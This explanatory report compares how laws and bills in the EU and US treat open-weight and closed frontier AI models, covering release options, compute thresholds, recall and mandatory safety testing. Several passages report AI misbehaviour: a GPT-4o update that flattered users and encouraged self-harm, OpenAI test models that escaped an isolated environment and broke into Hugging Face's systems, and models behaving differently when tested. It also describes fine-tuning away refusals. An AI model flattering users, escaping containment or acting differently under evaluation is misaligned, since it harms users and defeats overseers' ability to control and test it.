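# Regulating Frontier and Open-Weight AI Models Alike: Preventing Harm Without Stifling Science

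## Open and closed models, and three meanings of equal rules

Companies distribute artificial intelligence (AI) models in two main ways. Some keep a model on their own servers and let customers use it over the internet. Others publish the model itself, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change it. The best published models used to trail the best private ones by a wide margin, but now trail by months. Lawmakers who want to prevent serious harm from powerful AI therefore have to decide whether one set of rules should cover both kinds, and how to write such rules without blocking the scientific work that published models make possible.

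### Weights, fine-tuning and the frontier

The main thing a developer publishes or withholds is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text, while the training software gradually adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. After training, the weights and a modest amount of code are enough to run or change the model. The weights are stored in ordinary files. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, lists six models whose weights range from 2.2 gigabytes, for a model that fits on a phone, to 758 gigabytes, for one that needs a server.

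Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to change what it does. It takes far less data and computation than the original training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, cites minority languages and medical note-taking as examples of what people fine-tune models for. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

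An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and training code. A closed model's weights stay with the developer, and users can reach it only through a service. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time, and it can be open-weight or closed. How close a model must be to count is partly a matter of judgment. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, estimated that the strongest of them was roughly three to six months behind the leading closed models in reasoning.

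### From hosted service to full publication

A developer can keep a model private, publish it fully, or choose an arrangement in between. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar scale with seven. In the table, an API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model.

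| Release option | What outsiders get | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Use from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | The same, plus fine-tuning on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | The weights | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 (Meta) |
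| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Nearly everything, under a restrictive licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Everything, for any use | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

A developer can also move down this table in steps, which is called staged release. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it published in four sizes over nine months. More recently, the Chinese developer Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, wider access and an API followed, and the weights came last. Giving approved users deeper access than the public has, under conditions, is called structured access. Leaks can cut a staged release short. Stability AI at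 first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days later.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. It requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. To make study and modification practical, it also requires the release of the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama models don't meet this definition, because their licence restricts use and Meta does not publish the training code. *K2-Horizon* is unusually open. Its release includes 21.6 terabytes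 of training data, 380 intermediate versions of the models and the logs of 58 training runs. The weights alone are enough to run and alter a model, so the distinction matters much less for preventing harm than for scientists who want to know why a model behaves as it does.

Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated that running DeepSeek v3 on one's own machines required eight Nvidia H200 chips, which cost about $256,000 before servers, although small derivatives of its sister model R1 ran on a personal computer. The largest models have grown since. Kimi K3, whose weights were published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) called it the largest open-weight release up to then. At one byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill the memory of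 about twenty H200s. Someone without that hardware can rent it or use a company that runs the published weights as a service. Such a company can filter requests and close accounts much as a closed developer does, but a user who objects can run the same weights elsewhere.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A developer that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, ban an account, tighten a safety filter or shut the model down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats the public release of the weights as the critical boundary, because after it the developer can no longer do any of these things.

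A copy on somebody else's machine sends the developer no record of its use, so the developer cannot detect abuse and has no account to suspend. The developer can supply a filter with the weights, but users can leave it out. A closed developer can fix a flaw for every user at once by replacing the model on its servers, whereas an open-weight developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it.

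Open and closed models differ most in whether they can be recalled. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders soon found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which users came to download more than three million times a month from the hosting platform Hugging Face. Had that model shown the same flaw, OpenAI could not have withdrawn it. Hugging Face could have deleted its own copy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts such removals as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who had kept the files could have posted them again. The European Commission's guidelines on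 general-purpose models (2025) list recall from the market among the measures it can request from a provider, but recalling an open-weight model could end only its official distribution, not remove existing copies. As Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can always open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release.

Some users, such as hospitals and laboratories, want to run their own copy of a model so that their data stays in-house and nobody else can change or withdraw the model. Closed developers have imperfect control over their models. Customers can sometimes use a fine-tuning API to override a hosted model's safeguards, and a thief who stole the weights would have everything a download provides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but expressed doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most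 sophisticated attackers.

### Training compute

Any rule for powerful models needs a way to pick them out. A common yardstick is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, favour it because developers can estimate it before they train, outsiders can in principle check it, and it rises with both capability and cost. The usual rule of thumb is

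C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting operations. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, or four more. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only some of the parameters are active for any one token, and for those models N includes only the active ones.

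DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is just under 10²⁵, the threshold above which EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. But the sum covers only the first and longest phase of training, and later phases also count towards the legal total. The European Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so this calculation cannot show whether the model exceeds the threshold.

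The formula estimates compute well. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that it came within about 6 per cent of a detailed count. Compute is a weaker guide to capability, and they warn that the link has weakened as developers find other ways to improve models, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. A training run's compute is also the same whether or not the developer publishes the weights, so it can't distinguish open models from closed ones.

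### Misuse, accidents and the chain of actors

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses a model to cause. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. An accident is harm that no person intended, whether from a flaw, a careless change or a model acting outside its instructions. The GPT-4o update was an accident because OpenAI did not intend to build a model that encouraged self-harm. Misuse and accidents need different remedies. Banning an account may stop a criminal but does not fix a flaw in the model. A corrected version protects the users who install it, but a criminal who prefers the old version will keep it.

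Between the raw computing power and the harm stand a number of parties, any of whom a law might make responsible:

- chip makers and cloud companies, which supply the computing power;
- data suppliers;
- the developer, which trains the model;
- modifiers, who change published weights and often publish the result;
- hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, which store and distribute weights;
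- deployers, which put a model to use in a product or service;
- final users.

A closed developer often fills several of these roles itself. The chain behind an open-weight model tends to be longer, with repeated modifications in different countries. Casper and colleagues observe that this makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm.

### What "alike" can mean

Regulating open and closed models alike can mean three things. The law could cover every model above some level of compute or measured ability, however its developer releases it. It could require every covered developer to perform the same duties, such as testing a model before release or reporting incidents. Or it could allow the same level of risk to remain for open and closed models once all safeguards are in place. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) comes close to this third meaning when it proposes tying open-weight release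 to concrete, testable safety criteria and withholding any model that cannot be released safely.

Equal coverage is compatible with equal duties or equal remaining risk, since a law can cover both open and closed models and then treat them differently. Equal duties and equal remaining risk are harder to reconcile with each other. Suppose a law requires every developer of a highly capable model to train it to refuse requests for help with weapons, and to add a filter that blocks such requests. Two firms build equally capable models. The first hosts its model, keeps the filter running and tightens it whenever someone finds a way around it. The second publishes its weights, so a user can discard the filter and then fine-tune away the refusals. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can be enough to remove them. The second model therefore leaves more risk of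 misuse, even though both firms complied with the law.

To bring that risk down to the level of the first model, the law would have to require more of the second firm than of the first. It could make the firm remove dangerous material from the training data, or it could set a lower cap on the capabilities of models whose weights a firm may publish. Tse and colleagues support both measures. They rate filtering training data among the most durable defences available, and they argue that capability thresholds may need to be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones.

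Identical duties can also burden firms unequally. A requirement to monitor users and suspend abusers is routine for a company that hosts its model, but a company that publishes weights cannot meet it, so for that company it amounts to a ban on publication. Supporters of open release may therefore complain that equal duties are too harsh on open-weight developers, while supporters of strict safety rules complain that they are too lenient, and both may be right about different clauses of the same law.

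Equal remaining risk is difficult to apply in practice because someone has to measure the risk. Tse and colleagues concede that estimates of remaining risk are more uncertain for open-weight models, because nobody knows exactly how well the safeguards will survive further training. An official comparing the two firms would have a fairly precise estimate for the closed model but only a vague one for the open-weight model.

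Equal duties for open and closed models do not always lead to unequal risk. The result depends on the kind of harm and on which safeguards still work after the weights are published. A model too weak to do serious damage poses little risk however it is released. Publishing the weights of a model that never learned a dangerous skill does not give anyone that skill, although a user might later supply the missing knowledge. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, out of their list of risks specific to open weights because they see no substantial evidence that publication makes it worse.

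## What current laws and bills ask of open and closed models

Most laws now in force cover both open-weight and closed models and give their developers nearly the same duties. These laws differ more in how much they require. The European Union (EU) requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce their models' risks, whereas American states mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. The clearest exception to equal coverage is a voluntary review scheme the White House drew up in August 2026, which reportedly excludes open models.

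### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, including a developer that gives the weights away. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the working test in the European Commission's guidelines, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Models built solely for scientific research fall outside the Act.

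Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had four main duties under Article 53 of the EU AI Act. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build the models into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, on the reasoning that open publication already provides much of the same transparency, but they must still meet the other two. Those based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there.

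To qualify for this exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission refuses the exemption if the provider charges for the model, or if the licence forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences require such an agreement, so the Llama models do not qualify even though anyone can download them.

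The exemption disappears altogether for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks arising from the most capable models and large enough to affect the whole European market. The law presumes such a risk when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that line. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that its model is an exception. Otherwise it takes on four further duties, whether or not it publishes the weights:

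- evaluating the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assessing and mitigating systemic risks;
- tracking and reporting serious incidents;
- protecting the model and its infrastructure against attackers.

Some of these duties are poorly suited to models with published weights. A developer with no record of how people use its model will learn of incidents mostly from the news, and there is no point in guarding weights that anyone can download. The Code of Practice, a voluntary July 2025 document that companies can follow to show compliance, makes some allowance for this. Signatories promise to secure a model's weights only until they publish them. The promise also lapses for any model less capable than one already available for download, so an open release can relax the security duties of closed competitors. *Beyond the Binary* says the Code takes into account the difficulty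 of monitoring misuse after an open release, and encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

The Code's central requirement applies equally to open-weight developers. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must determine that the remaining risk is acceptable. This nearly holds open and closed models to the same limit on remaining risk, but each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, signed the Code, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements, but has to show by other means that it does.

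The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission's main proposal to amend the Act, the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, mostly concerned later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use in hiring. It did not change the open-source exemption or the 10²⁵ presumption.

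### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a compute threshold ten times as high as the EU's. According to the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes operations the developer uses to fine-tune or otherwise materially modify an earlier model. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

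Any developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects employees who report dangers.

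SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. A developer deploys a model under the law when it makes the model available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes posting the weights online. The only provision that treats open weights differently requires the framework to explain how the developer secures its unreleased weights, so it does not cover weights already published.

These duties are much easier for an open-weight developer to meet than a duty to monitor users would be, because SB 53 sets no minimum standard of safety and requires no official approval. A developer can comply by writing a framework suited to open release and following it. Such a framework could commit the developer to testing how a model behaves after fine-tuning instead of suspending accounts. The incident-reporting duty is the same for open and closed models, but the state may receive fewer reports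 about open-weight models even if they cause just as much harm. The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and a company that hosts its model can discover many incidents that a company that published its weights will never see.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's SB 53 as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of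 large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Neither California nor New York exempts models with published weights, and Illinois appears not to either.

The compute thresholds matter more to open-weight developers than the duties themselves. DeepSeek placed its best V4 model only months behind the leading closed models, yet the main training phase of V4-Pro used less than a tenth of California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's law would cover the model only if the later training phases used more than nine times as much compute as the main one. A law can therefore apply the same rules to open and closed models and still fail to cover an open-weight model close to the frontier, because its developer trained it with relatively little compute.

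### The White House review framework

The federal government has taken a different approach from the states. In early June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The order is titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the order lets officials classify the tests that identify a "covered frontier model" and leaves the decision on each model to the director of the National Security Agency.

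On 4 August officials showed AI companies the framework that puts the order into practice. The administration has not published it, but people who attended or heard about the meetings described it to Axios for its *Scoop*. They said the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". A developer may give the government such a model for up to 30 days before release. During that time the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and even the developer's employees have limited access. The framework reportedly excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release.

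The exclusion of open-weight models may not be permanent. Officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to these models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Mitchell also reported that some people expected the framework to change as the technology developed. The August account is still the best available, but it is four months old, and outsiders cannot check whether the exclusion still stands because the text remains private.

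Open-weight developers are divided over their exclusion from the voluntary government review. Nolan reported that some thought it would help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that the government had reviewed, and some companies did not know whether they could submit an open-weight model. Nolan also pointed out that the exclusion leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American review would probably not reach Chinese developers anyway, but it could have given American developers such as Nvidia a way to have their models examined before publication, while a release can still be prevented.

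The government has also acted against a closed model. According to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026), it pulled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, in June 2026. The legal basis for the removal remains unclear, and a voluntary review scheme gives no obvious authority for it. The removal could work only because Anthropic had kept the weights under its own control.

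### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal would put frontier models under a civilian agency and give that agency explicit power to stop them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first released a 269-page discussion draft on AI in June 2026. A separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, followed. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists it as H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees the same day.

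The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds duties in levels as companies grow. Each level keeps the duties of the one below it.

| Developer | Size over the past 36 months | Added duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Any | Report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
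| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual independent audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, with a report at least every six months |

A violation can cost up to $1 million a day. The verification organisations must judge whether a company's framework and safeguards are good enough, while an auditor only checks whether the company followed its own framework. The bill requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of both.

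That standard is the same for every very large developer, but it could favour either open or closed release. An assessor would have to count two facts as reasons to expect more harm from open weights: they cannot be recalled once published, and their safeguards are easy to remove. The assessor could also count their scientific and commercial uses as benefits. The bill allows a model with greater benefits to carry more remaining risk than a less useful one, but it gives no method for comparing a likely gain for many researchers with a small chance of a disaster.

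The FRONTIER Act contains no exemption for open weights. It lists "releasing a model weight" among the changes that can count as a substantial modification if they call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that publishes a model it has previously only hosted would therefore have to issue a new report covering any new assessment, rather than rely on its report on the hosted version. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to write criteria for such modifications. Like California's law, the bill requires large developers to describe how they secure weights, but only nonpublic ones.

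The bill also addresses marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. It does not count the risk from information that anyone could find in a similar form elsewhere, as long as the other source is not a foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly trained and adaptable model. A developer could therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's open-weight model, which would stop companies from justifying each dangerous release by the one before it. However, the clause on weapons covers only "assistance that is not publicly available" and does not repeat the restriction on other models, so a developer could argue that help from a downloadable model is publicly available. The dispute matters because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model's help from the public after its release.

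#### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could take effect as soon as the government served it on the developer, and would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it based on a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing within the department, but courts could generally review an order only once it was final. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

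An order would also cover, unless it provided otherwise, any model that someone made by changing the original's weights, including by fine-tuning or merging it with another model, and any later model trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. These provisions seem aimed at open-weight models, because a closed developer's customers rarely have the weights to change. But under the bill, an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. A stranger who had already downloaded the weights and fine-tunes them alone appears to fall outside that list, even though the order would cover the resulting model. An order could probably make the developer take down its official copy and stop supporting the model, but it could not do to an open-weight model what the government did to Fable 5.

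The requirement that a risk be *imminent* also suits hosted models better. Officials can wait for better evidence before acting on a hosted model that seems worrying but not yet dangerous, but if a developer is about to publish weights, they may lose their only chance to act by waiting. The bill lets the Secretary act before deployment, so officials could stop publication in time, but only if they could already show that the risk was present or impending.

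The bill would make this section the only way for any part of the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the government acted against Fable 5 for that reason, it would have to follow the new procedure next time. The bill also lets officials raise its compute and revenue thresholds but not lower them. This protects small developers from a gradual expansion of regulation, but it leaves the agency unable to respond if efficient training keeps producing dangerous models below 10²⁶ operations. Economical open-weight developers are among the most likely to produce such models.

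The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers in the areas it covers. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. Federal opposition to state rules predates the bill, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, and earlier attempts went further. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under the FRONTIER Act, states could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI and protect children from it.

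### Other proposals in Congress

Two lesser-known bills take opposite approaches to open release. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026 would have the Federal Trade Commission write disclosure rules for model developers, but would exempt fully open-source models, according to Legisletter's summary, *H.R. 8094*. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. It would forbid any deployment by developers that did not comply, and the ban expressly includes open-source release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

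The exemption makes sense in a disclosure law, because a developer that publishes its data and code has already told outsiders more than a disclosure form would. It makes less sense in a law about dangerous capabilities, because publishing this information doesn't make a model less dangerous. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the opposite weakness if it aims for equal treatment. It requires the same evaluation for both kinds of model, so officials get the same information about each. But a developer that has complied can then publish its weights, and nobody can reverse that if the evaluation missed something.

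Senate leaders have been negotiating a broader bill that would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give federal courts a role, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), published in September. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government could block the release of certain unsafe models and that companies could challenge its decisions in court. The bill would apply to the most capable models. The negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had not published a text by mid-September. A duty to design against catastrophic risk could heavily burden open-weight developers if courts expected a design to withstand fine-tuning, and hardly affect them if courts considered only the model as released.

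Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The laboratories they evaluate could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

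The draft's limits on government power drew the most criticism. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that evaluators would need no licence and that officials would have to prove the imminent risk to a court before they could block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first and defend the order afterwards. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Having to go to court first matters especially for open weights, because a developer could publish them while the court was still deciding, unless the judge granted a temporary ban.

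Another House group, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, announced a bipartisan proposal on 19 November 2026 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Jacobs' office. The proposal is an outline, so it does not settle the definitions of deployment, modification and public availability that determine how the FRONTIER Act treats open weights.

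### The regimes compared

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Main requirements | Published weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | Guideline of 10²³ operations | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | Exempt from documentation if the licence is truly open |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk (in force) | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | No exemption |
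| California SB 53 (in force) | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency reports, safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | No exemption; security duty covers unreleased weights only |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No exemption |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, incident reports, annual audits from 2028 | Apparently no exemption |
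| White House framework (voluntary) | State-of-the-art closed models with national security risks | Government review of up to 30 days before release | Excluded as of August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ operations; more duties by revenue and spending | Reports, audits, independent verification, emergency orders | No exemption; publication can require a new risk assessment |
| H.R. 8094 (bill) | Foundation models | Disclosure under Federal Trade Commission rules | Exempt if fully open-source |
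| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The largest models, by compute | Federal evaluation before deployment | Expressly covered |
| Senate negotiations (no text by mid-September) | Most advanced capabilities | Duty of care; government power to block release | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | Registered evaluators; court-approved blocking | Unclear |

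## The case for one safety test for every capable model

No American or European law now in force requires a model to pass an official test before release. The best-known advocate of such a test is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models. In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, he wrote that "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing".

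Critics accused Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei of wanting to ban open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the argument began when Kimi K3 came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, and dozens of companies signed a letter defending them, but Anthropic did not. Amodei replied that he had never sought a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He accepts that open weights may carry more risk than closed ones, because developers can hardly monitor their use and cannot withdraw them. He wants tests to establish whether a given open model is riskier, and whether its developer can reduce the risk, before anyone writes the answer into law. The tests would look for help with cyberattacks and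 biological weapons, and for signs that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI*, argued against any exemption for open models. Harris, a former Meta employee who teaches at Berkeley, set out to draft special rules for them and found that nearly every rule he thought of made sense for closed models too. Closed developers would find the rules much easier to meet, but he did not think this justified exempting open models. He wanted governments to register models above a threshold, require tests and audits, block models that failed, and hold developers liable for reasonably foreseeable misuse.

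Harris went further than Amodei by calling for a pause on new open-weight releases until removing a model's safety features cost nearly as much as training a similar model from scratch. One of his students had installed Llama 2 Uncensored, a modified model without Meta's safeguards, on a laptop in only 15 minutes. The model then answered questions about making bombs.

### From licences to tests

Much of this debate goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They identified three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model in wide use, and models spread quickly through publication, copying or theft. They proposed safety standards, outside scrutiny and risk assessments before release. For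 the most dangerous models, they also considered licences. A developer might need one licence to deploy a model widely and another to develop it, since a thief could steal it before deployment. They called open release an important public good, but thought it prudent to hold back potentially dangerous models until developers could show that release was safe.

American governments have since preferred disclosure to licences. The Biden administration's voluntary commitments of 2023 covered testing but gave nobody the power to hold back a release, according to Noqta's *White House voluntary frontier AI framework 2026*. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The state then settled for the disclosure duties in SB 53.

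In June 2026 Amodei urged the government to go beyond President Trump's voluntary reviews and make testing mandatory, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) set out the details. The Institute for Security and Technology likened the plan to aviation regulation, because the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed the tests. OpenAI had published a plan eight days earlier, but the evaluators in that plan could not block a release.

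### Four premises

The argument for a single test rests on four premises:

1. A model's danger depends on what it can do.
2. Tests can measure dangerous abilities before release.
3. If publishing the weights exempted a developer from the test, the law would reward publication.
4. The test can spare weaker models, including most of those from universities and start-ups.

#### Danger follows capability

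A model that cannot help anyone make a weapon is safe in that respect however its developer releases it. A closed model with dangerous abilities can still do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' refusals to test their hacking ability, according to *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya. The break-in happened during a test, so a test before public release would not have prevented it, but the incident shows why a law about dangerous capabilities should cover closed models as well as open ones.

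But danger does not depend on capability alone. Harris listed nine reasons why open models are more dangerous than closed ones, including that nobody can limit how much a user generates, and Amodei accepts that publication may add risk. Capability is therefore a good basis for choosing which models to test, but a poor one for deciding whether they pass.

#### Tests can measure it

Tests are better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than at showing that it cannot. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can test a general-purpose model exhaustively, because it can attempt too many tasks. Users also find new abilities after release by fine-tuning the model, connecting it to other software or asking it to reason step by step. A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

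According to Ojha's summary in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Amodei argues that some risks are now specific enough to test for. That may be true of hacking, where testers can watch a model break into a practice network. The testing methods needed for a full legal regime are less mature. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's parallel plan relied on evaluation methods that did not yet exist, and Anthropic concedes that there is no mature industry of independent evaluators.

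Passing an unsafe model by mistake is also more harmful when the model is open than when it is hosted, because nobody can correct the mistake after release. To keep the remaining risk the same for both, a regulator would have to test the open model more thoroughly or require a wider margin of safety.

#### An exemption rewards publication

If the government could block dangerous closed models but not open ones, a company that expected its model to fail the safety test could avoid the test by publishing the weights, the only form of release that nobody can reverse. The White House framework already treats open and closed models differently in this way, although its review is voluntary, so companies have little to avoid.

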